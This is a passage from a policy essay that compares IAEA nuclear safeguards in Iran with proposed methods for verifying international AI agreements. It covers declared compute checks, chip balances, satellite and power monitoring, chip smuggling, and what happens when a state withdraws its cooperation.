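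The benefit of sharing intelligence earlier depends on what those governments knew and when, which is still unclear. A tip about Natanz in 2001 would have allowed inspectors to ask questions, but Iran did not yet owe them design information. A tip about Kalaye Electric could have led them to a breach that had begun in 1999. Unshared intelligence is the best of the rival explanations for why safeguards missed the sites before 2002, because inspectors needed to know where to look, and neither a Protocol nor a special inspection could supply that knowledge.

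## What checking declared compute can show in an AI agreement

Proposed international agreements on AI would give inspectors a task much like the IAEA's. A state would declare its largest collections of AI chips and what it used them for, and inspectors would check the declaration. As of December 2026, nobody is verifying a treaty that limits AI development, so these arrangements exist only in papers and a few prototypes.

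Governments are still at the stage of making appeals. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most capable AI models and possibly an international oversight body. In July, Fortune (2026) covered a letter in which employees of leading AI companies asked for internationally coordinated tools. It added that some experts favoured a deal like nuclear arms control.

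*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a more specific case, in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computing. Data centre operators keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A joint secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and asks for managed access if they don't match. Most of these measures have counterparts in IAEA safeguards.

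### What a state would declare

Developers train an AI model by using specialised chips to perform a huge number of calculations, which gradually adjust the numbers inside the model, called its weights. They use similar chips to run the finished model for users. The computing power used for both is called compute.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why a verifier would track compute. High-end AI chips have relatively few other uses, and a large training run needs thousands of them, usually in data centres that consume a lot of power. Datasets and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up very little physical space, and electricity and water have too many uses besides AI. Nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium for similar reasons.

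Under this scheme, a state or company would declare which large groups of chips it owns, perhaps through a registry of individual chips, and what it did with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven include a registry of chip locations.

The declarations of use would be far more sensitive than anything in a uranium inventory, because they would include the training code, data and weights, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to test this information without being able to read or copy it.

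The scheme covers only large-scale compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. This threshold serves a similar purpose to the IAEA's significant quantity, but it is much less stable. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in 2040 as today, whereas developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute. A threshold that covers every dangerous training run now may miss some in a few years.

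### The checks and their nuclear counterparts

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two goals. The verifier must establish that the declared uses of compute comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. Each goal has two parts:

| What the verifier checks | Nuclear counterpart | Example from Iran |
|---|---|---|
| The state described its declared uses accurately | Correctness | Iran reported uranium as lost when it had used it in experiments |
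| The declared uses follow the rules | Limits on enrichment in the 2015 nuclear deal | Iran exceeded those limits at declared plants |
| Known data centres have no unreported uses | Completeness, but at a place inspectors can visit | Iran secretly irradiated uranium in the Tehran Research Reactor |
| The state has no hidden data centres | Completeness | Iran tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric |

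In practice, checking declared uses and looking for unreported work in known data centres both resemble tests of correctness, because the verifier knows which building to visit and has a record to compare with the machines. Only the search for hidden data centres raises the problem inspectors faced in Iran before 2002, when they did not know where to look.

This match is loose, though. Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's distinction between correctness and completeness, and they count an unreported use of a known data centre as a failure of completeness because the state left it out of its declaration. They are right by definition, and I group it with correctness only because a verifier can look for it with instruments at a declared site.

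A correct declaration doesn't establish compliance with the rules either. A company could truthfully declare that it trained a model on prohibited biological data, and it would still have broken the agreement.

Separating declared sites from hidden ones is useful because a government that wants to cheat will normally choose the route least likely to get it caught. Suppose a verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching secret work in a declared data centre but only a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden one. A government that can afford to build the hidden one then faces a 10 per cent risk of being caught, and better instruments at the declared site would not raise that risk. The cost of a second data centre might still deter some governments.

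The checks a verifier needs depend on the rule. If an agreement only capped the number of chips a state could own, the verifier could ignore how the state used them and focus on finding undeclared ones. If an agreement only required companies to run certain safety tests, the verifier would only need to confirm that they had done so. A ban on certain kinds of training would be much harder to verify, because the verifier would have to show that no such training had happened anywhere.

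### How a verifier would check declared use

One approach is to keep a record of the work that cannot be changed afterwards. A device called a network tap copies data passing between machines or in and out of the data centre. It turns the data into a hash, a short string of characters that would be different if the data were altered. The verifier receives only the hashes and the times, while the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later asks about a particular hour, the operator has to produce data that matches the hashes from that hour.

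*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a system for checking declared work against the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. If the declared work accounts for all the traffic, the verifier can be confident that the operator is not doing undeclared work there.

The verifier can also repeat some of the training. A developer saves copies of a model during training, so a verifier can start from one copy, run the declared code on the declared data and check whether the result is close to the next copy. It would do this only for a random sample of the segments between copies, because repeating them all would take as much compute as the original run. If the developer has falsified 20 of 1,000 segments and the verifier recomputes 100, it has about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment. As with the fuel assemblies in a reactor,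 the sample comes from a list that the inspected party supplied.

Recomputation may not exactly reproduce even an honest developer's work, because chips round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. If the verifier tolerates small differences, a dishonest developer may be able to fake a record that falls within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list further tests against such fakes but treat the problem as unsolved.

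Both sides also need somewhere to do the recomputation. One option is a small, secure data centre where the verifier supplies the machines and the developer controls what information leaves, which might be only a "yes" or "no" on whether it complied.

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, while three include recomputation. Inspectors could count chips, examine seals and cameras, and compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, but they could not tell what a chip was calculating by looking at it.

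The chips themselves could provide evidence of what they run. Some already have security features that can sign a statement about which program produced a result. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model confidentially. But these features were not built to resist a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar protections, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

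The people who work on a model are another source of evidence. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. A verifier could interview some of a developer's staff or give them a safe way to report violations. This needs little new technology, but a government might confine secret work to a few loyal people, and AI systems may reduce the number of people that work requires.

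Engineers have begun to build some of the missing equipment. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on a small group working on it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips.

| Method | What exists in 2026 | What still needs development |
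|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | Established practice in nuclear safeguards | Agreed access to data centres, with protection for secrets |
| Hashed records of network traffic | Published designs and Amodo's pilot project | Taps for the fastest links between chips, and reliable ways to interpret the traffic |
| Recomputation of samples | Research methods and the same pilot project | Tests that catch faked records, and secure data centres that both sides trust |
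| Reports from the chips | Security features in some AI chips | Protection against a government that controls the chips |
| Power measurements | Ordinary electricity meters | A reliable way to infer operations from power use |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Established practice in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined government |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That seems plausible for declared data centres, since most of the parts exist in some form. But a demonstration on one rack is weak evidence that the methods would work across 100,000 chips whose owner was trying to defeat them.

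### A compute balance

A verifier could also compare totals, much as the IAEA does with the material balance for uranium:

unexplained operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time − reported operations

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second. This is a realistic order of magnitude, since Baker and colleagues use a peak of 1.98 × 10^15 for NVIDIA's H100 chip. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they achieve only part of their peak speed, a share known as utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the data centre can do:

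100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

The operator reports training runs and other work that add up to 9.5 × 10^25 operations. The difference is about 9 × 10^24, or 8 per cent of the total.

The operator may have done secret work, or the chips may have been slightly less busy than the verifier assumed. The gap disappears if utilisation was 36.7 per cent, but grows to about 3.5 × 10^25 if it was 50 per cent, which is common in training.

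Utilisation is hard to estimate. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If the verifier's estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the balance has a standard error of about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is larger than the gap. For a 95 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, as in the uranium example, the secret work would have to reach about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, more than 40 per cent of the data centre's monthly capacity.

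The verifier could assume that every operator runs its chips efficiently and demand an explanation for any shortfall. This would make it harder to hide work, but honest operators with inefficient software would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the expected efficiency. They also suggest checking whether power use over time fits the declared work, which could reveal secret work that doesn't show up in the totals.

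*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that the total number of training operations, even if measured perfectly, is weak evidence of whether a developer followed rules on how it trained or used a model. Its proposed system would therefore record individual pieces of work and audit a random sample.

Now suppose that the state also has an undeclared site with 20,000 of the same chips. At the same utilisation, they can do:

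20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

The balance for the declared data centre does not change. Its 100,000 chips can still do 1.04 × 10^26 operations a month, the operator still reports 9.5 × 10^25, and the gap is still about 9 × 10^24. The state can do about 1.24 × 10^26 operations a month in total, but none of the extra work runs on the declared machines, so even measuring their utilisation to a hundredth of a per cent would not reveal it.

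If the state had moved the 20,000 chips out of the declared data centre, inspectors would easily notice, because they would count 80,000 where the records showed 100,000. If the chips had gone straight from a factory or a smuggler to the hidden site, the count at the declared data centre would match the records. Uranium that Iran never declared likewise stayed out of its material balances.

Even at declared sites, secret use of chips is harder to detect than removal of uranium. Inspectors who arrive months after someone removes uranium can still find it missing, but a chip used for secret work in March is back in its rack in April, looking exactly as it did before. An annual count would therefore reveal very little about how an operator used its chips, and the verifier would need records made at the time of use.

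### Who draws the nuclear comparison

In a 2023 review, Baker drew lessons for AI from the history of nuclear verification and concluded that, with substantial preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had managed. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so governments might also agree to disclose the locations of data centres.

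The review recommended starting with a limited system and giving it the authority to expand quickly once governments had the political will. All the strongest nuclear systems followed weaker ones. Iran's case suggests the authority to expand matters more than starting early. The IAEA had a limited system in Iran for decades, but it needed Iran's consent to expand it, and Iran withdrew its cooperation with the Protocol twice.

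Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2025 framework, returned to the comparison in June 2025, during the bombing of Iran. He argued in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that a verifier could watch the supply of AI chips far more easily than the supply of nuclear material. Advanced chips depend heavily on two companies, TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines for producing them. By contrast, nine countries already have nuclear weapons. The argument is a good one for new chips, since a verifier could watch a few factories, but it applies less to the millions of chips that companies have already bought.

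Brundage also thought an IAEA for AI would not be enough. Few people doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, but its credibility did not prevent a war. A verifier might track the ten largest data centres fairly easily but find the top 100 much harder. It might also have very little time to react. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, whereas a dangerous change to an AI system could conceivably take hours or less.

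In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools, without taking a side on whether the world needs such an agency for AI. The counterpart of a nuclear inventory would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips to cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand it.

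The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control, like nuclear disarmament, would fail if nobody could check whether states had kept their promises. Daley accepts the comparison only for methods. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, but a country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the AI race may have no similar reason to hold back.

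Daley also warns that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach, because the access that reassures one side may expose the other's secrets. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required such inspections.

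These authors are not fully independent of each other. Baker wrote the 2023 review and led the 2025 framework, and Brundage worked on both that framework and the study by Harack and colleagues. Their broad agreement that states could verify rules on declared compute is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on keeping monitored facilities within the rules than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Some of the technical work has the same emphasis. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* adopts the division of goals from the 2025 framework but excludes undeclared computing resources.

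## Finding compute that was not declared

Audits of declared data centres cannot reveal chips at a hidden one, so an AI agreement would need some counterpart to the Additional Protocol. It could include some form of wider declarations, short-notice visits, managed access and comparison with outside information, but the visits would probably work less well for chips than they do for uranium.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to be the first part of verification to fail. As developers learn to do the same training with less compute, the sites inspectors need to find get smaller and look more like ordinary buildings. Chips that inspectors have already located don't become harder to monitor in the same way.

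### Declaring chips before they reach a data centre

The most useful new declarations would cover chip manufacture. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A manufacturer could report each chip's serial number, and inspectors could follow the chip through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some tracking of production, but only three include factory inspections. Without inspections, a verifier would depend largely on the manufacturers' own figures.

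Sales records would help find chips that left the factory before tracking began. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies mainly on manufacturers' and distributors' records from the previous few years. International inspectors could check a sample of these records instead of reading them all.

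States could also declare new data centres when they decide to build them, as modified Code 3.1 requires for nuclear facilities. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in Epoch AI's data centre directory, puts the average time from the start of work on a building's shell to full operation at about two years for Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. That lead time would let inspectors agree on monitoring before the chips arrived, although a state could probably fit chips into an existing building much faster.

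### A chip balance for a whole country

With these declarations, a verifier could do for a country what the IAEA does for a plant:

unexplained chips = delivered − located − retired

Suppose that suppliers have delivered 1,000,000 AI chips to a state, inspectors have located 940,000, and the state says it has retired 20,000.

1,000,000 − 940,000 − 20,000 = 40,000 unexplained chips

In the four-step model of finding a hidden site, this gap is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show where. It would be serious if the chips were in use. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in two years, so 40,000 could do it in about one. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared prohibit training above a fixed number of operations. Two set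 the limit at 10^27, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24.

The gap could also come from errors in the records, especially those for older chips. Suppose suppliers sold 300,000 of the million chips before tracking began, and that figure has a standard error of 10 per cent, or 30,000 chips. If the standard errors for located and retired chips are 5,000 and 4,000, and newer deliveries have none, the balance has a standard error of about 30,700. The gap of 40,000 is only 1.3 times that. For a 95 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, as in the uranium example, about 100,000 chips would have to be missing. If better records cut the error for older chips to 1 per cent, the detectable amount would fall to about 23,000, well below the gap of 40,000.

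Retired chips need checking too. Iran hid uranium by reporting it as lost in processing, and a state could hide chips by reporting them as scrapped. Inspectors would want to record the chips' serial numbers and see them destroyed.

Smuggled chips are harder to account for. Those taken straight to a hidden site count as neither delivered nor located, so the balance is still 40,000 missing chips. Smuggled chips in a known data centre can conceal a shortage. If 30,000 of the 940,000 chips that inspectors counted were smuggled, they have found only 910,000 of the delivered ones, and 70,000 are missing. Inspectors would discover this by matching serial numbers, but not by comparing totals.

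Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is inferred smuggling that nobody detected. Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives that journalists had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

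Researchers can already trace most frontier AI chips to an owner, but they have located far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The data centres Epoch AI had identified housed only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

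### Tracking chips instead of searching for data centres

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that verifiers should focus on chips instead of trying to detect secret data centres, mainly because a developer could divide a training run among many sites. A state might put 5,000 chips in each of 20 data centres instead of 100,000 in one. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and the world already had roughly 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. Even if dividing the run made it 30 per cent more expensive, a government could afford it. Each year's new chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, so after three years the same computing would need only about 1.5 megawatts per site.

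They also point out that the agreement would regulate AI chips, and that most data centres had few or none. When they wrote, AI used less than a fifth of data centres' power. Inspectors who toured every large data centre would spend most of their time in irrelevant buildings, some of which would hold a government's classified networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories were needed to make AI chips.

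This argument works well for chips that have not been made yet but less well for those already sold, and it depends on every chip-making country cooperating. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 910B chips, so a chip balance for China would need Huawei's records as well as Nvidia's. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centre construction. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if tracking worked perfectly, verifiers would need to search for hidden data centres only when the agreement began.

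### Satellite images and the Horinger estimate

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A data centre of this size covers about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers usually found on much larger buildings. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In a small test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt limit applies only if nobody is hiding anything. If someone is actively concealing data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

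Epoch AI's work on Horinger shows how much outsiders can measure at a large site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in commercial satellite images and estimated how much heat they could remove. From that they calculated that the computers in four buildings could use 286 megawatts. They excluded nearly identical buildings elsewhere on the campus because these had far fewer cooling towers. They judged that three of the four buildings were operating, partly from moving fans and water vapour.

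The images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated that the three operating buildings had the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

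This is impressive for people who never entered the site, but the interval is more than twice as wide as the 40,000-chip gap in the balance. Inspectors can use satellite images to decide where to go, but they still have to count the chips. Huawei was also not hiding the campus, and Epoch AI could use company disclosures and a local government announcement. Even then, images may not show who owns or uses the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips at another large Chinese site as only "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance.

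### Electricity records

Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites if the verifier can trust the records. Parshall studied clusters of 16 H100 chips, the largest that the MIRI treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, but most use far less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly constant load.

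A cluster is harder to notice if it shares a meter with a much larger user, and Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could mask one. A training run of 10^26 operations over two years would need about 131 such clusters. If inspectors visited 5,300 of the possible sites at random over the two years, their chance of missing every cluster would be:

(1 − 5,300 ÷ 235,000)^131 ≈ 0.05

Inspectors would therefore need about 2,650 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 clusters, so inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. These figures assume that inspectors always notice the chips when they visit the right building. If they noticed them only half the time, they would need about twice as many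 visits.

This kind of search has some precedent. BC Hydro, an electricity company in British Columbia, looked for cannabis growers who were stealing power, often at sites that used about as much as one of these clusters. It compared the power entering parts of the grid with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

Scher and Thiergart were much more pessimistic than Parshall, and thought even a 6-megawatt site was probably too small to find by its power use. They differ mostly because they assume the verifier is trying to catch different actors. Parshall assumes that grid data are honest and leaves out off-grid power, which is reasonable for a government looking for a rogue company. But a government hiding its own data centre could falsify the records or supply the power itself.

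Parshall also gives a rule for how reliable detection must be. A rational government cheats if its chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If it expects to gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from discovery, only a chance of detection above 90 per cent will deter it. A government that thinks advanced AI would give it a lasting advantage might expect an even larger gain.

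### Location checks, insiders and intelligence

Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme for locating future chips, in which each chip uses a secret key to answer signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server gets its reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check reveals only a rough location, which protects the owner's privacy. But an owner who extracted the key could have another device send the replies, so the chips would need much better protection against tampering.

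China has already objected to alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in Nvidia's chips. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had met Nvidia over "serious security issues" that included these features. US authorities have also put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, but buyers in China have learned to look for them, according to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*. The Institute for Security and Technology warns in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that even when Nvidia's H200 chips are exported legally, the licensing conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

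Insiders might reveal secret work that instruments fail to detect, and a state that divides the work among many sites has to involve more people. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster needs about one repair visit a year, so 131 clusters would need at least one or two technicians, and electricians and internet providers might also notice something unusual.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation stayed secret. That may be true of a private company, but it is less convincing for a state that can choose loyal staff and control its own records. MIRI is also defending a treaty that depends on these operations being detectable.

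Foreign intelligence agencies can search without the state's permission, but Baker and colleagues note that third parties find it hard to verify the agencies' reports. Some information can be collected without spies or the state's consent. Krawec rates a public database of AI news, patents and hardware shipments, modelled on one that IAEA analysts use, as highly feasible. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* already includes an open database that uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips have gone.

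### Short-notice visits and the secrets they expose

Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which could serve the same purpose as complementary access. Under rules like the Protocol's, inspectors could visit an undeclared place only to resolve a question, such as a gap in the chip balance or a power line that the state's declaration did not explain.

A day's notice of a visit would help a cheating state more than it does under the Protocol, because chips leave no traces like the uranium particles found at Kalaye Electric. Workers could carry 16 chips out of a building in an afternoon. Ten thousand chips would fill about 1,250 eight-chip servers, which would be much harder to move in a day, and the cooling and power equipment would probably still be there when inspectors arrived. Visits would therefore work best at large sites.

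Inspectors would only have to check whether a building contained AI chips and whether the chips' serial numbers were in the registry. They would not need to see a company's code, data or models, and the state could cover screens and unrelated equipment.

Daley's warning about secrets applies even to this limited access. Chip inventories could show how quickly a state can mobilise its compute and which facilities support its security services. An adversary could also store harmless-looking data and analyse them later with better AI. Governments that fear this restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access. Daley proposes letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. But he acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state, and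 it would not restrain foreign intelligence agencies.

Governments may refuse such inspections, though Harack and colleagues reached their hopeful conclusion about data centres under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. However, they expect severe political resistance to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

The 1983 article in the IAEA's bulletin predicted that states would never accept searches for hidden plants, but most of them agreed to the Additional Protocol after the discoveries in Iraq. A crisis can make governments accept access they had ruled out, though not all of them will.

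### Where chips and uranium differ

The nuclear comparison works best for the largest projects, which need chips from a few manufacturers and more power than a state can easily hide. It is weaker when developers spread training across many small sites.

The nuclear comparison fails most clearly when a developer uses chips abroad. A centrifuge can only enrich uranium that is physically inside it, but a developer can rent chips in another country over the internet. No chips would then be missing from the records of the developer's own country, and the host country's inspectors might have located every chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a requirement for providers to identify their customers. Only two of the eight proposals include such a requirement, and only one would restrict access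 to cloud services for countries outside the agreement. Daley accepts that a deal between the United States and China would also need the cooperation of other states that host chips.

AI chips also have many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium does. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100 chips. Inspectors may have to consider more of these data centres each year as training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the efficiency of training methods triples annually, so a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

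Finding a site late is also worse for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors who discover undeclared uranium can still seal it, but by the time they discover a hidden data centre, the developer may have finished training a model and copied it elsewhere.

### When a state withdraws its consent

Iran stopped applying the Protocol twice, the first time within a day of the Board's vote to report it to the Security Council. Inspectors under an AI agreement could lose access to undeclared sites just as quickly if that access were voluntary. The binding agreement should therefore require it from the start, although the loss of ordinary inspections in Iran since June 2025 shows that a binding agreement does not guarantee access either.

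Verifiers should also know which evidence they would still have without the state's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods partly by how much access they need. The same distinction shows what would probably survive a withdrawal:

| Evidence | After a state withdraws |
|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Foreign suppliers can still report; the state's own factories stop |
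| Satellite and thermal images | Continue |
| Electricity records | The state's power companies stop sharing them |
| Location checks on chips | Owners can disconnect the chips, though their silence would be a warning |
| Visits and official interviews | End |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Continue, with greater danger for the whistleblowers |

The chip balance would go out of date quickly. If the state made 20,000 chips a month in its own factories and stopped reporting them, the number of unexplained chips could rise from 40,000 to 140,000 in five months. Inspectors who returned later would have to reconstruct what had happened to those chips, as the IAEA had to for Iran's centrifuges.

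Chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence could make withdrawal less attractive. A state that expelled the inspectors would risk losing the use of its declared chips, though not of older or smuggled ones without this feature. Three of the eight proposals include a form of licensing built into the chips' firmware. But governments would have to accept chips that foreigners could disable, and China complained to Nvidia over an allegation that the company's chips could be shut down remotely.
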